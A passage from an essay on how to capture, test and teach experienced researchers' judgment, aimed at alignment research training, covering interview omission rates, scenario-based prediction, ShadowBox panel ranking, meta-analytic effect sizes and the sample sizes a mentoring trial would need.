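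The two observers marked 26 different points between them, so by this calculation they missed about four. The true number missed is probably higher, because both observers tend to notice the obvious decisions and miss the subtle ones. Neither can mark an option that the researcher silently considered and rejected. The calculation also works on two interviews about the same project, and it estimates what is missing better than saturation does.

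Another substitute is prediction. If an account captures how somebody chooses, it should help another person foresee choices that played no part in writing it. The team needs situations that stop just before the researcher decided. *Developing and preliminary testing of temporal occlusion decision scenarios in dynamic contexts* sets out three stages for making them:

1. Extract the parts of the judgment, for which the paper recommends cognitive task analysis.
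2. Produce scenarios that cut off before the decision.
3. Test the scenarios.

For the probe project, one scenario could show the plan, the notes and the run tracker as they stood at 11:10 on Monday, just after the 58% result, with four possible next steps. A competent researcher reads the account of how this man works, then predicts which step he chose. Anyone in the field will guess many of the choices, so a second, equally competent researcher makes predictions from the same scenarios without the account. If the second predictor gets 14 of 30 right and the first gets 20, the account looks useful, but a difference of that size could still be luck. The study would need more scenarios or several predictors in each group.

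The researcher should also face some of the scenarios again two months later. If he picks the same step as before only 75% of the time, we shouldn't expect a predictor to do much better, however good the account is.

An account of an expert's judgment can predict his decisions well and still explain them wrongly. It may describe him as distrusting round numbers when he actually distrusts any result that arrives sooner than he expected. The two rules will lead to the same step in most scenarios, so the error goes unnoticed until somebody writes a scenario in which they differ. Capturing his bad habits will also raise the prediction score as much as capturing his good ones, since the predictor only has to match him.

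Testing whether beginners improve comes closer to what most people want to know, but it is hard to tell what caused the improvement. *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* (Feldon and Stowe) points out that earlier studies of training based on cognitive task analysis did not separate the effect of the content from the effect of the lesson design. A beginner may do better because the material came from a good interview or because somebody organised it well. Advice can also help beginners without describing what any expert does, so improvement is poor evidence that the interview recovered anything.

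### Comparing Nanda's essays with his recording

Experienced researchers sometimes write down their judgment unprompted. Leo Gao did so in a list of lessons, and Neel Nanda went further in spring 2025 with a series of essays on how he does research. The essays follow a project from choosing a problem through exploring and testing one's understanding to writing up, and one is about research taste. Nanda compares acquiring taste to training a neural network, where the judgments that get quick and frequent feedback improve soonest.

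The essays are an unaided account, from someone who has thought about his methods and wants to pass them on. They should be about as complete as an unaided account gets. And because Nanda had filmed himself doing research in November 2022, anyone can compare the account with the work. The test needs no permission and perhaps a week from three people:

1. Two people who know interpretability mark the decision points in the recording separately, without consulting the essays.
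2. A third person, who hasn't seen the recording, lists every piece of advice in the essays that is specific enough to act on.
3. Together they go through the decision points and ask whether any advice favours one of the options Nanda had, and whether he took that option.
4. They do the same with another researcher's advice, such as Gao's list.

The third step needs a strict rule for judging whether the essays cover a decision. When the model's error began to jump during training, Nanda could have investigated the jumps or ignored them and studied the trained model. Advice to move fast favours ignoring them, while advice to be suspicious of odd results favours investigating. If the essays contain both pieces of advice and don't indicate which matters more at such a moment, they do not cover the decision.

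In a hypothetical result, the recording contains 40 decision points. The essays' advice matches Nanda's choice at 12 of them, points to a different option at six, and doesn't cover the other 22. The omission rate is 55%, and a third of the applicable advice conflicts with what he did. If Gao's list covers just as many points, the essays contain sound general advice but not much about how Nanda in particular decides.

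He may have changed his mind in the two and a half years between the recording and the essays. He also wrote the essays for people learning to do research, and could reasonably have left out anything he thought a beginner wouldn't need. An hour's interview with him, with the recording on the screen, would help separate the changes of mind from the omissions. It would also let the team measure the third quantity, the number of decisions he explains when asked but never mentions in the essays.

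We couldn't learn much about experts in general from this, because it involves one person and one small project that he picked for an audience. But it would give a real omission rate for an alignment researcher, and nobody appears to have published one.

### What a failure to recover shows

Sometimes an interview produces nothing, as when the researcher with the probe could not say why he stopped at 86% and wrote up his results. The lab would like to know whether he relied on unwritten knowledge, which a better question might bring out, or on a skill that can't be written down as rules. If it was a skill, the lab should stop interviewing him and let students practise beside him.

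Suppose a second interviewer gets the expert to say that he stops once two unrelated subjects give scores within a few points of each other. If somebody else can use that rule to predict when he stops, and a student can use it to stop sensibly, the knowledge was only unwritten. His stating a rule is not enough to show this, because people can give a fluent reason that played no part in the decision.

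An expert's failure to state something in an interview is weak evidence that it can't be stated. In the cricothyrotomy study, each of the 46 steps was on the list because somebody had put it into words, yet the average surgeon still left out a third of them after an interview designed to elicit them. All of the omitted steps were therefore knowledge that people can state. The study also can't show how much the operation depends on skill that can't be put into words, because no such skill could be on the list.

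A lab can work out roughly how much one failed interview should change its mind. Say it starts with even odds that the reason for stopping is uncodifiable, and that an interview recovers an unwritten reason 40% of the time, about the share of missing steps that the surgeons' interviews recovered. After one failure the chance that the reason is uncodifiable is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 62.5%

A second failure would raise it to 74%, but only if the two interviews were independent, and they usually aren't. If he stopped because of a deadline he would rather not discuss, he won't mention it to the next interviewer either. Trying a different method is more useful than repeating the same one, so the notes should record what the interviewer tried and for how long, as well as the missing answer.

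The team can also look for the expert's reason for stopping without asking him. They write 30 versions of the decision, varying the score, the number of subjects tested, the days left before a deadline and the cost of another run, and he chooses whether to stop or carry on in each. If he stops whenever two new subjects agree, whatever else changes, the team can state a rule that he follows but could not state himself.

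Stating a rule doesn't guarantee that anyone can use it, as Polanyi's formula for the bicycle shows. One decision on the colonoscopy checklist is how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. A teacher who takes a few seconds to mention that decision scores a point for completeness, but the junior doctor still doesn't know how hard to push.

The best evidence that a skill can't be put into words would come from learners. If students who have read everything anyone could state still choose badly, and improve only after months of practice with feedback, then practice taught them something the statements lacked. Someone might still put it into words later, as happened with much of what the papers on sapphire had left out.

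## Training people with the results

A lab that interviews its experienced researchers probably hopes the interviews will improve its newer staff's decisions. Thirty pages of transcript won't help a beginner much, so someone has to turn the decisions recorded there into material she can practise on.

### From transcript to lesson

A worked case takes the learner through one real project and stops at each decision point. For the invented probe project, it would show her the 58% result on the city statements, ask what she would do next, and then tell her what the researcher did and why. It should include the day and a half he lost on other layers, because a learner who reads only the steps that worked won't find out what made him give up a sensible idea.

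A decision table combines several cases and begins with what the learner will see. The rows below come from the invented cases and Thomas Kwa's journal. The last column is guesswork until someone has watched beginners.

| What you see | What to do first | What a beginner may do |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour vanishes completely in one condition | Read the whole prompt in runs where nothing happened | Read the runs where something happened |
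| A classifier scores far below chance on part of a test | Find out what those items have in common | Leave them out and report the rest |
| Several repairs all give the same score | Question the explanation behind the repairs | Try another repair |
| A score looks too good for the task | Look at what the model did | Report the score |

Whoever writes the table has to decide how general each row should be. Commoncog's *The Tricky Thing About Creating Training Programs* retells how Jennifer Phillips and her colleagues interviewed Marines who were good at spotting roadside bombs. In one town, a rug hanging over a balcony meant an attack that evening, which was no use to anyone posted elsewhere. The idea of a trigger point applied in other places too. Whoever set off the bomb needed a marker on the road, such as a telephone pole, a pile of rocks or spray paint, to judge when a convoy had reached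 that point.

"Check whether the prompt went over the length limit" is too specific, like the rug, because it depends on one lab's software. "Check that both conditions received their instructions in full" will still be useful when the software changes. A row can also be too general, like the warning about missing important cues in the table for business leaders.

Learners then need practice with feedback. In the physics laboratory course described in *Teaching critical thinking* (2015), students were repeatedly told to compare their data with other data or with a model and then act on the comparison, and these instructions were gradually withdrawn. Afterwards, the students were 12 times more likely than a control group to propose or make improvements to their methods without prompting. That ratio could mean 12% of students compared with 1%, or 60% compared with 5%. All the sciences use this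 habit of comparing and acting, so nobody needed long interviews to discover it. Some of the benefit of training based on interviews may likewise come from the practice rather than from what the experts said.

### Ranking options against a panel

Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, wanted to prepare firefighters for earthquakes and terrorist attacks, which few of them had experienced. His method, later called ShadowBox, lets a trainee compare her reasoning with that of experts who aren't in the room. Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, describe the procedure:

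1. A panel of experts works through a scenario in advance, ranks the options at each decision point and explains the rankings.
2. The trainee reads the same scenario. At each decision point she ranks the options, which may be actions, goals, cues to watch or information to look for.
3. She writes her reasons in a small box, which forces her to pick the important ones.
4. She sees the panel's ranking and reasons, including a minority view if the experts disagreed.
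5. She writes down what the experts noticed that she had missed.

Klein and Borders think trainees learn by comparing their reasons with the experts', though trainees like to see whether their answers matched. They trace the idea partly to a 1950 study by Bloom and Broder, who gave struggling students the think-aloud protocols of successful ones and let them work out the differences. The struggling students' test scores rose. Recordings made to study researchers could therefore also be used for teaching.

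Hintze tested the method on newly promoted fire officers. Klein and Borders then tested Marines and Army lieutenants on a version without a discussion leader, using scenarios about encounters with civilians. The fire officers' scores are on a different scale from those of the Marines and lieutenants.

| | Fire officers | Marines | Army lieutenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees who saw the panel's answers | 14 | 29 | 30 |
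| Comparison group, same scenarios without the answers | 15 | 31 | None |
| Time for four scenarios | Within one day | About 3 hours | 47 minutes on average |
| Match with the panel, first scenario | Not used | 46% | 48% |
| Match with the panel, last scenario | 86.9 | 59% | 58% |
| Comparison group, last scenario | 73.6 | 44% | – |

Klein and Borders describe the military results as improvements of 28% and 21%, but these are relative figures. The Marines' agreement with the panel rose by 13 percentage points. Each scenario had three or four decision points, so the average Marine agreed with the panel on about one more decision in every two scenarios.

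The comparison groups make the first two tests fairly strong. The Marines in the comparison group also ranked options and wrote down their reasons, so practice alone can't explain the difference. However, the whole feedback group came from one camp, and about half of the comparison group came from another. Klein and Borders checked for a difference between the camps and found none. The lieutenants had no comparison group, and all took the scenarios in the same order, so the last one may have been easier.

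The choice of experts is a bigger problem. Klein and Borders began with eight and excluded five, whose answers did not fit the approach the training was meant to teach, which was to build civilians' trust. They had a reason, since those five had extensive combat experience but had seldom cooperated with civilians. But the score then measures how far trainees adopted the approach of the remaining three. Senior alignment researchers disagree about which directions are promising, so an organiser who drops the dissenters from a panel will teach trainees the organiser's own opinion.

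The tests also ended on the day of the training, and neither military test measured behavior on the job. Both authors worked for the company named after the method.

### Comparison with ordinary courses

A course based on interviews should beat the course an expert would have designed unaided, or the interviews were a waste of time. LearnLab's *Cognitive task analysis*, an online reference entry, quotes a 2007 handbook chapter by Clark, Feldon and others that describes three such comparisons:

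- First-year medical interns learned to insert a catheter into a central vein. One group heard an expert surgeon's usual lecture, and the other heard a lecture based on interviews with two experts. Both had the same time for questions and practice. With real patients, the second group needed fewer attempts with the needle, asked for help less often and finished sooner.
- Students on a new course in troubleshooting radar systems solved more than twice as many faults as students on the existing course, and in less time.
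- People who learned to use spreadsheets from an expert's strategies scored 89% on a test. Those who followed a commercial course scored 64%, and those who worked mostly by themselves scored 34%.

The catheter study is the most convincing because practice time was equal and counting needle attempts doesn't depend on anyone's list of correct steps. In the other two studies, the new course may have been better organised as well as containing better information, which is the objection Feldon and Stowe raised.

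Results measured in such different units can be combined only after converting them to an effect size. The usual one is the difference between the groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary:

d = (average of the trained group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

Suppose people on an ordinary course average 60 on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. Training with an effect size of 0.87 would raise the average to 68.7, which is higher than about 81% of the scores on the ordinary course. A randomly chosen person with that training would outscore a randomly chosen person from the ordinary course about 73% of the time.

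The figure of 0.87 comes from a 2013 meta-analysis by Tofel-Grehl and Feldon, which *Self-Efficacy Change Associated with a Cognitive Load-Based Intervention* (Feldon, Franco and colleagues, 2018) cites as evidence of a large advantage. The meta-analysis pooled studies that compared courses based on cognitive task analysis with courses whose content came from other sources. It included fairly few studies, and the effect varied substantially with the kind of cognitive task analysis and the training setting. The average is therefore a poor predictor of the effect for an untested method and setting, such as critical decision interviews with alignment researchers.

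Lee's earlier meta-analysis gave an even larger figure, 1.72. Lee found 318 studies, of which seven qualified, and took 39 comparisons from those seven. But Lee calculated the effects from trainees' scores before and after a course, so they include everything that people would have learned from any course. Suppose that two groups start at 40 on a test with a standard deviation of 12. The group with the interview-based course ends at 60 and the other at 52. The effect from before to after is

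(60 − 40) / 12 = 1.67

but the advantage over the ordinary course is only

(60 − 52) / 12 = 0.67

Even 0.87 looks high. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (2003) found that training in organisations generally has an average effect of 0.63 on learning. If interviews add 0.87 on top of an ordinary course, they add more than ordinary training usually achieves. That is possible, since experts leave out so many of their decisions when they teach, but bias in the studies could also explain part of the effect.

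Small studies are especially likely to overstate an effect if researchers publish mainly their significant results. With ten people in each group, a difference reaches statistical significance only if the measured effect is at least 0.94 standard deviations, so the published studies will show a large average effect even when the true one is modest. The people who run the interviews often also design and test the course, so they know what is on the test and want the course to work. Some studies also give the new course more practice time or a better teacher, and a meta-analysis can't remove that advantage.

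### A biology laboratory course

Feldon's own biology project comes closest to testing this approach on research skill. He interviewed three biologists about how they do research, and his team turned the results into scripts for short videos, covering topics from spotting a promising pattern in data to drawing conclusions that the data justify. A biology professor who had won several teaching awards first recorded lectures on these topics in his own way. He saw the scripts only afterward, then recorded the lectures again in the same room and clothes.

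His own lectures stated principles and illustrated them with examples, while the scripted ones listed actions and decisions step by step. The team compared eight pairs of videos in 83 segments. The scripted version contained more of the useful information in 33 segments, and his own version contained more in none.

The team first described the course in 2010. Its 2018 analysis appeared after the 2013 meta-analysis but uses older data, from 2,078 undergraduates over five terms from 2008 to 2010. The team randomly assigned laboratory sections to one of two sets of videos. Neither the students nor the teaching assistants knew there was a study. Students watched each video at home, then again in class.

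At the end of the course, students studied inheritance in fruit flies and each wrote a report. The team scored the reports on four factors:

| Part of the report | What the score covered | Advantage for the interview-based videos |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Context, and accurate use of earlier work | Not significant |
| Hypotheses | Whether they were testable and had scientific merit | Not significant |
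| Results | Choice, presentation and analysis of data | Not significant |
| Discussion | Conclusions, alternative explanations, limitations and significance | d = 0.36 |

The team had decided in advance to give the discussion the most weight, because the course gave everyone the same question, hypothesis and methods. The discussion also requires the most judgment. An effect size of 0.36 puts the average student who had the interview-based videos above about 64% of the other group. That is less than half the average in the meta-analysis, but it is respectable for no more than 80 minutes of video and a comparison with an unusually good lecturer. The students never had to choose an experiment, so the study can't show whether the interviews would have improved those choices.

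Research training also aims to keep people in the field. According to the grant abstract on Grantome, the project would follow students through their degrees, and the team expected more of those who saw the interview-based videos to stay in biology. The 2018 analysis covers reports and motivation but not whether students stayed in biology. Up to a third of the data for some measures were missing, partly because students withdrew or didn't hand in work. If the interview-based videos persuaded struggling students to stay, their weaker reports would have made the videos' effect on reports look smaller than it was.

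Feldon and colleagues found that students' general reasoning ability explained more of the variation in reports among those who saw the professor's own lectures than among those taught explicit steps. Explicit steps may therefore help weaker students most. People admitted to an alignment research programme have already passed a difficult selection, so they may gain less. The tutors in Cho and colleagues' study, who did better with an interview-based framework than with no guidance, were also beginners.

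### Exercises for alignment trainees

The simplest exercise uses a recording of a researcher at work. The trainee pauses it before a decision, writes down what she would do next and why, and then resumes the recording. Sports researchers use a more systematic version, which Commoncog describes through an interview with Peter Fadde. A video of a tennis serve cuts to black around the moment the racket meets the ball, and the viewer says what kind of serve it was. When the video stops 50 milliseconds before contact, experts are still right about 85% of the time, while novices lose most of their accuracy. As training progresses, the video stops earlier. Fadde adapted the technique to train a college baseball team to recognise pitches, and reported better batting.

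Experts are bad at saying what they look for in a serve, so the researchers hid parts of the picture. Covering the racket hardly affected the experts' performance, but covering the lower half of the server's body made it much worse. An alignment lab could hide parts of a recorded session in the same way. If experienced viewers predict the next step equally well without the plot of the model's error, they are getting their cues elsewhere, perhaps from the code.

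Neel Nanda's recording would be good enough for a first attempt at this training. A trainee could pause it when the model's error begins to jump and write down the first thing she would check. Watching the rest would show her how quickly an experienced researcher moves on and how small his steps are, but not whether his next step was a good one. If she wrote "check the learning rate", her answer would be marked wrong for not matching the recording, even though a viewer later suggested that the learning rate was the cause.

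Having trainees rank candidate experiments and compare their rankings with a panel's partly addresses that problem, because trainees see several people's reasons. The follow-ups to the probe's 94% result would make a good first scenario. One expert might put reading the top-scoring statements first because it takes half an hour, while another might prefer trying the new subject because its result would settle more. A trainee who hadn't considered how long each experiment takes would learn that some experts do.

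The questions should cover more than what to do next. Klein and Borders report that child-protection caseworkers tried to follow the official guidelines when choosing between actions, and that questions about priorities and which cues to watch distinguished the highly skilled ones much more clearly. Similarly, a trainee might know that she should read transcripts, so asking which five she would open reveals more.

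A panel can agree and be wrong, so for small experiments the team should run every option and show the results alongside the rankings. The exercise also can't teach trainees to think of good experiments, because it gives them the options. An organiser can partly make up for this by asking trainees to write down their own idea before they see the list.

Trainees can apply the same idea to research directions, where the real outcome may take years, by guessing a mentor's verdict. Before a meeting, the trainee scores ten project ideas from 1 to 10, then writes down the scores she expects from her mentor, with a reason for each. The mentor scores the ideas without seeing the trainee's numbers. They then spend most of the meeting on the largest disagreements. Klein and Borders suggest something similar for managers, who would share their own rankings to help staff anticipate them, without claiming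 the rankings are right.

It is important to collect both the trainee's own scores and her predictions of her mentor's. Klein and Borders asked trainees what they would do and, separately, what they thought the panel would do, and many trainees disagreed with the experts. A trainee who learns to predict her mentor while keeping a different opinion has gained something. If her own scores drift towards his, she may have developed good taste or only learned to defer to him. The exercise gives quick feedback on what the mentor thinks, but none on whether his favourite directions succeed.

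Another exercise comes from the work on roadside bombs. Phillips's team found that the most successful Marines thought like the people who planted the bombs, so the team built a video game in which trainees planted them. Commoncog quotes her as saying it went very well, but gives no figures. Two alignment trainees could each take a working experiment, introduce a fault that produces an exciting result, then swap and look for each other's fault. The feedback would be better than in any of the other exercises because the person who introduced the fault knows the answer. Trainees would learn which symptoms go with which faults, but not how common each fault is in real work or how to become suspicious when nobody has warned them.

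### How many trainees a trial would need

None of these exercises has good evidence behind it in alignment research, and a mentoring programme could test one by randomly assigning some trainees to it. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect d at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 15.7 / d² + 1

| Effect expected | Where the figure comes from | People per group |
|---|---|---|
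| 0.87 | The 2013 meta-analysis | 22 |
| 0.63 | The Marines, compared with those who got no feedback | 41 |
| 0.36 | The biology reports | 122 |
| 0.30 | A cautious guess for trainees who are already able | 175 |

A trial needs 44 people to reliably detect an effect of 0.87, and 350 to detect an effect of 0.3. With an intake of 60, a programme could reliably detect only effects of about 0.74 or more. With 100 people that threshold falls to 0.57, and with 200 to 0.40. Most of these thresholds are larger than the effect in the biology course. A programme that admits 60 people twice a year would need about three years to reach 350, unless it shared the trial with other programmes.

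Running the small trial anyway could do harm. If the true effect is 0.3, a trial with 22 people per group has about a one-in-six chance of a significant result. Any significant benefit it found would have a measured effect of at least 0.61, about twice the true effect. The programme might then build its curriculum around that figure.

Testing everyone before the training reduces the number of trainees needed. If scores before and after correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the first score cuts the group size by 36%, from 175 to 112. The comparison group should spend the same hours on the same cases without seeing anyone else's reasons, as the Marines did. Each mentor's trainees should be split between the groups, so that the trainees of a few excellent mentors don't all end up in the same one. Trainees who share an office will talk about the exercises, which will make the effect look smaller, so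 the team should ask them at the end what they heard.

The outcome measure matters as much as the numbers. Agreement with the panel is easy to score, but it only shows that trainees have picked up the panel's views. Papers or jobs a year later are closer to what a programme is meant to produce, but they also depend on the mentor, the project and luck, so a modest benefit from the training would be hard to detect.

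The best choice for a first trial is probably the diagnosis task with known causes, in which researchers divide their confidence between a bug, an artifact and a real effect. Because the causes are known, the Brier score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. People who had no part in the training should prepare the cases, and trainees should take the test several weeks after the training ends. The task covers only one kind of judgment, so a trial of the mentor exercise would need a different test, such as predicting which of the programme's own small projects will produce a usable result within two months.

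The team should publish its chosen measure and planned analysis before the first trainee starts, and publish the result even if the exercise makes no difference.
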